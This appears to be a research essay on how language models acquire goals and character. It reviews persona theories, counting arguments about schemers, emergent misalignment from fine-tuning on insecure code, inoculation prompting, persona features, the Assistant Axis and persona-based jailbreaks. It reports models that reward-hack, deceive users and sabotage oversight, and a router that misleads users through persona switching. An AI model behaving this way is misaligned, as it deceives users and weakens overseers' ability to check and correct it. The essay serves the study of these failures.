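Suppose a base model favours an impatient forum user over a patient tutor by 1,000 to 1, and each of ten training answers is three times as likely to come from the tutor. Together, the answers multiply the tutor's odds by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, so the tutor ends up ahead by about 59 to 1. Reward training follows the same formula, with the exponential of the reward in place of the evidence. Marks and colleagues consider the strict version of this view, that training only reweights what the base model already contains, somewhat too strong, because post-trained models also have a few features that their base models lack.

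One argument that a post-trained model's goals might come mostly from its personas starts from the view that post-training adds little that is new. If so, the machinery behind a model's goals would also come mostly from pretraining. The experiments with ciphers and chess gave mixed evidence for this view.

Marks and colleagues' other reason is that reusing personas is a simple way to fit the post-training data. A model that can already simulate people pursuing all sorts of goals has flexible machinery for pursuing goals. Nearly all post-training for assistants consists of conversations, and it rewards behaviour that a helpful, knowledgeable person might show. Adjusting an existing character would take less change than building a separate system for pursuing goals. They compare this to the forelimbs of vertebrates, where evolution adapted the same set of bones from a common ancestor for different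 purposes rather than adding a second, unrelated limb.

The analogy better supports the claim that training reuses existing structures than the claim that the result resembles what came before. A bat's wing and a whale's flipper share their bones with a human arm, but one could not predict flight or swimming from the arm. Heavy post-training might likewise turn the mechanisms behind a persona into something unlike any character in the pretraining text. The persona account would then be right about where the system's goals came from but less useful for predicting what they are.

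Another difficulty for the persona account is that reward can produce goal-directed behaviour without any persona, as it did in the networks that learned Go from random weights. Marks and colleagues accept this but argue that a pretrained network has an easier option, which is to use a persona it has already learned. The dispute is therefore about how long that option remains the easiest. The account is also hard to test by looking at behaviour after the fact, because human writing contains a character to match almost anything a model might do.

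### Is there anything behind the persona?

Even if the Assistant has goals, other parts of the system might too. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views without settling on one.

| View | What might have goals besides the Assistant |
|---|---|
| Operating system | Nothing. The language model is like a neutral simulator, and all the goals belong to characters in the simulation. |
| Router | A simple mechanism, learned in post-training, that chooses which persona responds. |
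| Actor | Another persona that plays the Assistant and might distort the part for its own ends. |
| Narrative | The story as a whole, for example one in which a helpful character gradually becomes corrupt. |
| Shoggoth | The language model itself, pictured as an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off. |

The router view is the least intuitive, and Marks and colleagues illustrate it with two personas. Alice knows about events up to 2025 and Bob only up to 2020. Developers train a model to answer questions well but to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or it could learn to answer as Alice most of the time and switch to Bob for questions about the Olympics. In the second case neither persona lies, because Bob doesn't know the answer, but the system as a whole still misleads the user, and a developer who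 checked only whether the persona was honest would miss the deception.

When the text isn't a conversation, post-trained models usually continue it much as base models do, which is some evidence against a strong shoggoth view. The Assistant's preferences do sometimes seem to affect such text, but several of the views can explain this. On the operating-system view, the Assistant's traits have spread to other characters, while on the shoggoth view, the model itself has acquired the preferences.

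### The counting argument

Some researchers try to predict a system's goals without knowing how it will acquire them. They argue that many goals are compatible with good behaviour in training and that people would want only a few of these, so a trained system will probably have some other goal. Joe Carlsmith discusses a version of this argument about schemers, AI systems that behave well in training in order to gain power later. In this version, a non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward, while a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well for now would serve all of them. There are therefore "more" possible schemers than non-schemers, so, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

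In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't generalize. Their example is a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers to each, so the number of functions that fit the training set has more than 430 million digits. Almost all of these functions give wrong answers to new problems, but the network learned to add. Training can also reach bad solutions. Goldstein and colleagues trained networks to fit their training data almost perfectly and do no better than chance on new data. The weights of these networks were often close to those of networks that generalized well.

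The mistake, according to Belrose and Pope, is to treat every possibility as equally likely. To get a probability from a count, one has to assign each goal g a weight μ(g). If C is the set of goals compatible with training and B contains the bad ones among them, then

$$P(\text{bad}) = \frac{\sum_{g \in B}\mu(g)}{\sum_{g \in C}\mu(g)}$$

In an invented example with a fixed set of 1,000 goals, one of them intended, the probability of the intended goal depends on how the goals are weighted. With equal weights, it is 0.1%. If each extra bit of description halves a goal's weight, and the intended goal takes 10 bits while the others take 25 each, it is 97%. If those lengths are swapped, it is about one in 33 million.

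Equal weights depend on how one describes the possibilities, so they are not a neutral choice. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random straight line drawn across a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The probability is 1/3 if one picks the line's two ends at random on the circle, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the line through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks the line's midpoint at random inside the circle. The word "random" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how to choose the line, and a "random goal" has the same problem.

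### Weighting goals by simplicity

Defenders of the counting argument replied that they had never meant to count functions equally. In comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, Byrnes argued that counting and simplicity are "two sides of the same coin". The reasoning is the same as for random weights and coin flips. A goal that fixes only 10 bits of a program leaves the rest free, so it has 32,768 times as many programs as a goal that fixes 25 bits, the same ratio as in the example above. Counting programs instead of functions therefore favours simple rules such as addition and predicts that networks will generalize.

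This answers the objection about addition, but the conclusion now depends on whether the intended goal is simple. Byrnes thinks it is not, because a specification that leaves the goal to chance is shorter than one that requires helpfulness, and most goals chosen by chance would not be helpful. He adds that training data rule out most wrong rules for addition but can't rule out a bad goal in a capable schemer, which gives the right answers in order to protect that goal.

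His reply assumes that a system's goal is a separate part that could hold any content, and that an inner objective becomes the goal of the whole system. Belrose and Pope argue that goals are better understood as patterns in behaviour, and that the second assumption need not hold. In their example, a hospital planner uses a language model to propose plans and a classifier to pick the one least likely to lead to a lawsuit. Searching through more plans might turn up strange ones that fool the classifier, such as endlessly cleaning the operating room, but not a plot to take over the hospital. Whether an inner objective becomes the goal of the whole is also a question for trained networks. The CoinRun agent had two components that disagreed, and no single part that held its goal.

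Byrnes also assumes a system that can already plan and deceive. He accepts that deception takes extra computation, because the system must track both the truth and its story. He also agrees that the argument has almost no force if such scheming is unlikely for other reasons, as it is for an agent playing CoinRun. The argument is therefore mainly about how a very capable system might pursue a bad goal without losing reward. It doesn't explain how the system would come to plan toward that goal.

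Researchers also disagree about which kind of simplicity matters. Belrose, writing in a forum discussion, would be "shocked" if networks' bias had anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. The seven-bit experiments did find a bias towards compressible functions, which counts somewhat against that prediction. But those experiments measured the function prior of small networks on tables of zeros and ones. Nobody has measured how much weight a large language model's training gives to helpfulness compared with, say, seeking approval.

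CoinRun is some of the little evidence available, and both sides can use it. Very many odd rules would have fitted the training levels even after the researchers moved 2% of the coins, yet the agent learned to seek coins. Counting every rule equally would not predict this. But seeking coins is a simple rule, and what people want from a powerful AI system may not be simple. One commenter replied to *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* that friendly goals would still be rare under almost any reasonable weighting. The essay's author answered that this only moves the counting up a level, to weightings, and compared it with counting possible DNA sequences. Very few of the sequences that could produce an animal as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, but evolution on land produced legs easily. The author still accepts that a count is some evidence. That seems right when nothing else is known,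 but each of the four accounts of goal formation implies a different weighting, and evidence for one of them should matter much more than the count.

### If reward training grows

These accounts lead to different expectations for language models that receive much more reward training relative to pretraining.

If reward mostly builds goals directly, pretraining should matter less as reward training continues. Two models with different pretraining but the same long reward training would increasingly tend towards the same outcomes, including the same unintended ones. The main protection against unintended goals would be varied training tasks that distinguish the intended goal from its substitutes.

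Byrnes did not intend his account for today's language models, which he doesn't expect to reach true general intelligence. If we apply it to them anyway, it suggests looking at what their rewards depend on. People have innate signals for company, play and the distress of others, but a reward for correct answers includes no such signals. More training on that reward would strengthen goals attached to whatever concepts best predict a high score, and any concern for people would have to come from elsewhere.

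Shard theory implies that the order of training would have lasting effects. A model rewarded first for honesty would bring honest tendencies to its later tasks, and they would influence which actions it tried and so which rewards it received. The same rewards in the opposite order could leave it with different values. But if a single computation came to earn reward across all the tasks, the result would look more like the chess program.

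Marks and colleagues expect their first reason to weaken as post-training grows, because a model that learns more from reward inherits less from its base. They are less sure whether the second will weaken. Reuse should remain the simplest solution as long as the tasks suit a human-like character, but it might not if developers trained models on, for example, genomic data or the direct control of hundreds of factories. It seems to them that the persona account predicted behaviour at least as well in 2025 as before, even though post-training grew substantially that year, but they offer no measurement of this.

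Pretraining data now include a great deal of text about earlier AI assistants, so a new model can learn the assistant character before its own post-training begins. Goals that one generation acquired through reward training could then pass to the next through ordinary text prediction.

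## What do experiments show about how goals and character change in training?

The accounts of goal formation differ on how training on one narrow task should affect a model's behaviour elsewhere. If training mostly selects among characters, a model that learns one bad habit should also pick up other habits of the people who have it. If training builds each tendency separately, the habit should appear mainly in situations similar to the training task.

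### Bad code and bad intentions

In early 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world when asked unrelated questions. The team called this emergent misalignment. A misaligned model is one whose behaviour tends towards outcomes its developers did not want. Training on secure code had no such effect, and the effect was weaker when the requests gave an educational reason for the flaws.

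Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same thing outside programming. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with good and bad answers. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set, asked every copy 44 other questions, and counted the answers that showed an intent to harm or control people or that promoted illegal or unethical acts. Only the copies trained on bad advice gave such answers, and this held in all eight fields. A model trained on bad advice about cars suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme or counterfeit money. Subtle errors in the training data had slightly more effect than cartoonish ones.

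Misaligned models still answer many questions normally. Wang and colleagues cite work by Turner and others in which models with as few as 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time and coherent answers 99% of the time.

Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can weaken a model's trained refusals, but that effect can't explain these results, because a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests became misaligned to a similar degree. Harmless training data can also cause some misalignment. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to state unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and it gave some misaligned answers. Training on popular tastes did not cause this.

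### Training examples as evidence

Marks and colleagues explain such results by asking what sort of character would give the training answers. Someone who slips security flaws into other people's code is more likely than most to wish them harm. The same reasoning explains why a model that learned to use archaic names for birds also stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the 1880s.

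On this view, Bayes' rule shows how quickly a few examples could change the model's character. In the table below, which uses invented numbers, the second column gives the probability the model assigns to each of three personas, and the third gives the rate at which each persona writes flawed code without being asked to. After a flawed sample, we multiply each persona's probability by its rate and rescale the results to add up to 100%.

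| Persona | Before training | Writes flawed code unasked | After one flawed sample | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 98% | 0.1% | 15% | 0.05% |
| Careless | 1.5% | 20% | 46% | 32% |
| Malicious | 0.5% | 50% | 39% | 68% |

Carelessness is the best explanation of one flawed sample, and malice is the best explanation of two.

If the data mix flawed and sound code, a large sample favors the careless persona when between about 4% and 34% of the code is flawed, and the malicious persona above that. Wang and colleagues also found that misalignment appeared only above a certain share of bad data: 25% was enough for health advice, while code needed 75%. Because the invented rates could have put the threshold almost anywhere, the example matches their finding only in having a threshold.

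The strict calculation also predicts that after thousands of flawed samples, the malicious persona would be practically certain and the model would give malicious answers to nearly everything. The real models did so less than half the time. One possible reason is that fine-tuning stops long before the model has used all the evidence. Another is that the data also fit a persona missing from the table, one who writes bad code but is otherwise decent.

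### Asking for the bad behaviour

The conditioning view also implies that training on the same flawed code should not change the model's character if the prompt gives an innocent reason for writing it. Suppose the user had asked for flawed code, and all three personas would comply equally often. The sample then multiplies all three probabilities by the same number, and rescaling returns them to 98%, 1.5% and 0.5%.

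Two teams tested this in 2025 with a method both called inoculation prompting. Tan and colleagues put the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every training conversation and removed it for testing. This greatly reduced emergent misalignment from training on insecure code, unpopular tastes and examples of reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring). The models still learned the narrow habit in each dataset.

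The content of the added sentence mattered. A prompt telling the model that its code often had subtle errors worked, but a placebo with nearly the same wording, which said only that users often ask for code, did not. This counts against the simplest alternative explanation, that the model ties whatever it learns to an unfamiliar opening line.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a small base model on solutions to programming problems that passed the one visible test but failed otherwise, a form of reward hacking. When the training prompts explicitly asked for code that worked only on the visible test, the trained model hacked less and solved more problems correctly than when they didn't. With two of the four prompts, it solved more than it had before training, even though every solution it had trained on was a hack.

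The team also measured how strongly each prompt brought out the bad behaviour before training. In four of five cases, prompts that brought it out more strongly also tended to inoculate better, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. However, the method can be sensitive to small changes in wording. Telling a model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct reduced its later flattery of users, but telling it to "respond" that way worked much less well.

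The fifth case doesn't fit the conditioning view well. None of the prompts made the small base model hack before training, yet training with them still helped. Wichers and colleagues think this model couldn't yet follow instructions. It may have learned to during the same training, and the prompts would then have begun to account for the hacks partway through. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) similarly reports that inoculation prompts often fail to elicit bad advice or broad misalignment before training, perhaps because the models refuse. Testing a prompt before training therefore only imperfectly predicts its effect.

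Tan and colleagues offer an explanation that does not need personas. Training changes the weights less when the model already expects the answer. For a single token with probability p, the gradient on its logit is proportional to 1 − p, so a prompt that raises p from 0.01 to 0.6 cuts that gradient by more than half. To test whether learned associations can have this effect, they first taught a model that "Bob" answers in Spanish, then fine-tuned it on answers in capitalized Spanish under the prompt "You are Bob." When tested without the prompt, the model had learned to write in capitals but had learned much less of the Spanish. A matching experiment with "Alice", who wrote in capitals, worked less well.

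Inoculation does not fully remove the unwanted trait. Tan and colleagues could still get misaligned answers from the inoculated models fairly easily, in one case with a short system prompt about the security of the model's code. (A system prompt is an instruction that precedes the conversation.) The models had learned something about misbehaving, but mostly showed it in particular contexts.

### Characters inside the network

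If fine-tuning selects an existing character, a pattern of activity representing that character should grow stronger. Wang and colleagues looked for such a pattern with a sparse autoencoder, which splits a layer's activity into features. They trained it on GPT-4o's activity while the model processed pretraining text, then applied it to GPT-4o before and after the bad-advice training. Of the 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity had grown most and tested each by steering, which means adding the feature's pattern to the model's activity or subtracting it while the model generates text.

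In pretraining text, the feature with the strongest effect responded mostly to the speech of morally questionable characters. Adding this "toxic persona" feature to the original GPT-4o produced answers in the style of a comic-book villain, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better. The change in its activity separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the comparison. Several of the other strong features represented sarcasm, and one of these was more active in models trained on obviously bad advice. Those models also gave more absurd answers.

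The strongest features represented types of character, and the same features steered misalignment in models trained on different subjects. These results are more informative than the fact that the final features steer misalignment, since the search was set up to find features that do. An autoencoder trained on pretraining text can miss new features, so the experiment is good evidence that a representation from pretraining is involved, but weak evidence that no new ones are.

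Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the analysis on four open models and looked for the features' origins. Steering single features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and brought misaligned models almost back to normal. The team searched a million web documents for the text most closely tied to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. If the persona account is right, the features should come from text like this. Showing that such stories caused the features would require pretraining a model without the stories.

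If fine-tuning only shifts the balance between existing characters, the shift should be easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code. Its rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. Training on good health advice instead lowered the rate to 0.5%, though that model remained more likely to write insecure code. The advice seems to have restored the general character but left more of the habit of writing insecure code.

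In 2025 work described by Marks and colleagues, Runjin Chen and others found directions in a model's activity, called persona vectors, for individual traits such as evil, flattery and a tendency to make things up. Adding a vector to the model's activity produces the trait. Training data, system prompts and examples in the conversation can all shift the activity along the same vector, which is some evidence that fine-tuning and prompting change character through a shared mechanism.

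### The Assistant's place among other characters

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped many characters at once. They instructed three open models to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and had each role answer 240 questions under five different system prompts. Averaging the activity over a role's answers gave one vector per role. The team then subtracted the average role from the model's ordinary behaviour:

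$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\bar{h}_r$$

Here $\bar{h}_{\text{default}}$ is the average activity when the model answers as itself, $\bar{h}_r$ is the average for role r, and R is the number of role vectors. The direction v, called the Assistant Axis, lies close to the direction along which the roles differ most. Reviewers and consultants are near the Assistant's end, and bards and ghosts are at the other end.

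Pushing a model away from the Assistant's end made it more likely to take a role literally. When Qwen 3 was told to act as a debugger and asked its name, it normally gave its real one. When pushed away from the Assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over ten years' experience. Pushing towards the Assistant significantly reduced harmful answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The jailbreaks tested assigned the model a persona, and they succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time without the push.

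To test whether the axis exists before post-training, the team extracted it from two post-trained models and used it to steer the corresponding base models. Given the opening "My job is to", the steered base models wrote more often as therapists and consultants and less often about religious purposes. So the direction already represented something like "helpful professional" before post-training, which seems to have added that the professional is an AI. In Gemma 2, the main directions along which roles differ were also nearly identical before and after post-training. But the base model was run on answers that the post-trained model had written, so the shared text may explain part of the match.

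Post-training places a model at the Assistant's end of this axis but does not fix it there. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, models stayed near that end while helping with code, but moved away from it when users discussed emotional troubles or pressed them about their own nature. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position. Models that had moved further were more likely to answer a harmful question, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Moving away did not always do harm, since models playing an angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant's end, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

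Lu and colleagues could also hold a model in place by correcting its activity h whenever it fell too low on the axis:

$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0)$$

The term ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position on the axis, with v scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5, the formula adds 2v when the position is 3 and changes nothing when it is already above 5. Applying the formula at several layers cut harmful answers to the jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability.

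This drift matters because goals have to hold across situations. If the latest message can move a model towards another character, testing it in one kind of conversation may reveal only the goals of the character that conversation brings out.

### Changing the text a model starts from

Better evidence about where character comes from requires changing pretraining itself, as Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens. They removed most discussion of AI from one model's training text. For two others, they added artificial documents, amounting to about 1% of the text, in which AI systems behaved either well or badly in high-stakes situations. They then gave the models thousands of scenarios with two possible actions and asked which an AI assistant would take.

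| Pretraining text | Chose the bad action, scenarios covered by the added documents | Chose the bad action, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to scenarios that the documents had not covered. The bad examples had little effect on the scenarios the documents covered and none on the others. A model that chose at random would pick the bad action half the time. The 45% may therefore partly reflect a small model with no clear preference, rather than a learned expectation that AI behaves badly, but random choice can't explain the fall to 9%.

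All four models then received the same post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model with bad examples also behaved better than the ordinary one, which would be surprising if models simply imitated the examples. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with a clear representation of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it.

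The good examples worked almost as well when they came late. After post-training, a model that saw them only in the last 1% of its base training made bad choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for one that saw them throughout. Timing mattered more in the image networks that began with blurred photographs.

The experiment was limited because each version was a single training run, the test was multiple choice, and post-training did not include the reward-based training on reasoning that developers now use. The good examples also failed to protect models from emergent misalignment, possibly because a few flawed samples can outweigh the effect of better pretraining. With the invented numbers in the table of personas, each flawed sample multiplies the odds of the malicious persona over the competent one by 500. Three flawed samples would therefore more than cancel a millionfold reduction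 in those odds from better pretraining.

### Traits that pass through numbers

Some training effects are hard to describe as evidence about a character. Cloud and colleagues reported one in 2025, which they called subliminal learning. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it generate sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a "student" model on the remaining numbers, and the student acquired the preference. This generally worked only if teacher and student came from the same base model. The choice of base model should have mattered less if the numbers had contained information about owls that any model could pick up.

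The linear approximation used earlier for lazy training shows why a shared starting point could matter. Let the teacher's weights be $\theta_0 + \delta$, where $\theta_0$ is the shared start and δ is a small change that gives it the trait. Let J contain the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, for whatever inputs the student trains on. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jδ. One small step of size η to reduce the squared error changes the student's weights by

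$$\Delta = \eta\,J^{\top}J\,\delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta\cdot\Delta = \eta\,\|J\delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

The student therefore never moves against the teacher's change, and moves along it whenever their outputs differ, even if the inputs have nothing to do with owls. If the student starts from different weights, its derivatives are different and the guarantee no longer holds. A step in the teacher's direction may also be too small to transfer a trait, so the formula shows only that transfer is possible.

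Subliminal learning fits an account based on weights better than one based on personas, because no human character is especially likely to write these particular numbers. Tan and colleagues found early signs that inoculation prompts can reduce it, which suggests the two mechanisms may interact.

### The coin flip

Marks and colleagues report another result that does not fit the strict conditioning view. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, a message in which a user promises to flip a coin. The Assistant will calculate the odds of a dice roll if the coin lands heads, and write a program for poisoning a city's water supply if it lands tails. The message breaks off just before the result. The model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Since the model was continuing the user's words, not the Assistant's, a pure predictor of text should have treated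 heads and tails as about equally likely.

The researchers then tried 50 versions, pairing each of five tasks the model prefers with each of five it avoids and swapping which task went with heads. The post-trained model consistently favoured the result paired with its preferred task. Its base model usually gave each result a probability of about 50%, so post-training must have caused the difference.

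The shoggoth and operating-system views can each explain this, as described earlier. The model may also have learned to expect stories in which the Assistant gets what it wants. A simpler version of that explanation is that post-training conversations contain far more requests for sums than for poison, and the model predicts accordingly. Pairing two harmless tasks that are equally common in training, but one of which the Assistant prefers, would help distinguish this from a preference about outcomes.

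### When the training signal is a reward

Most of these experiments fine-tuned models on examples, which contain a lot of information about who might have written them. A reward is a single number and contains much less. Wang and colleagues therefore trained o3-mini, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers in four subjects. The model also became misaligned in many cases, and a version without safety training became more so. Its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" or names like AntiGPT. Rewards with so little information could hardly have specified a whole villainous character, so the character was probably already available in the model.

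Rewarding bad advice directly is artificial. Real reward training is more likely to go wrong by rewarding answers that only look right, and an experiment with this kind of reward had different results. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real programming problems, it gave no misaligned answers to the 44 questions, but it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight of its work. Tice and colleagues cite later work by MacDiarmid and others that found emergent misalignment in a realistic post-training set-up, so the milder outcome doesn't always hold.

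The cheating model comes closest of these cases to having a goal that reward created. Deceiving users and undermining checks could help a model score well, while praising tyrants would not. But the toxic persona feature was also more active in this model, and a dishonest employee would behave in much the same way. One way to test these explanations would be to subtract the feature. If the sabotage stopped, a persona was probably involved. A goal tied to the reward would be the better explanation if the sabotage continued and the model also learned ways to raise its score that no human cheat would think of.
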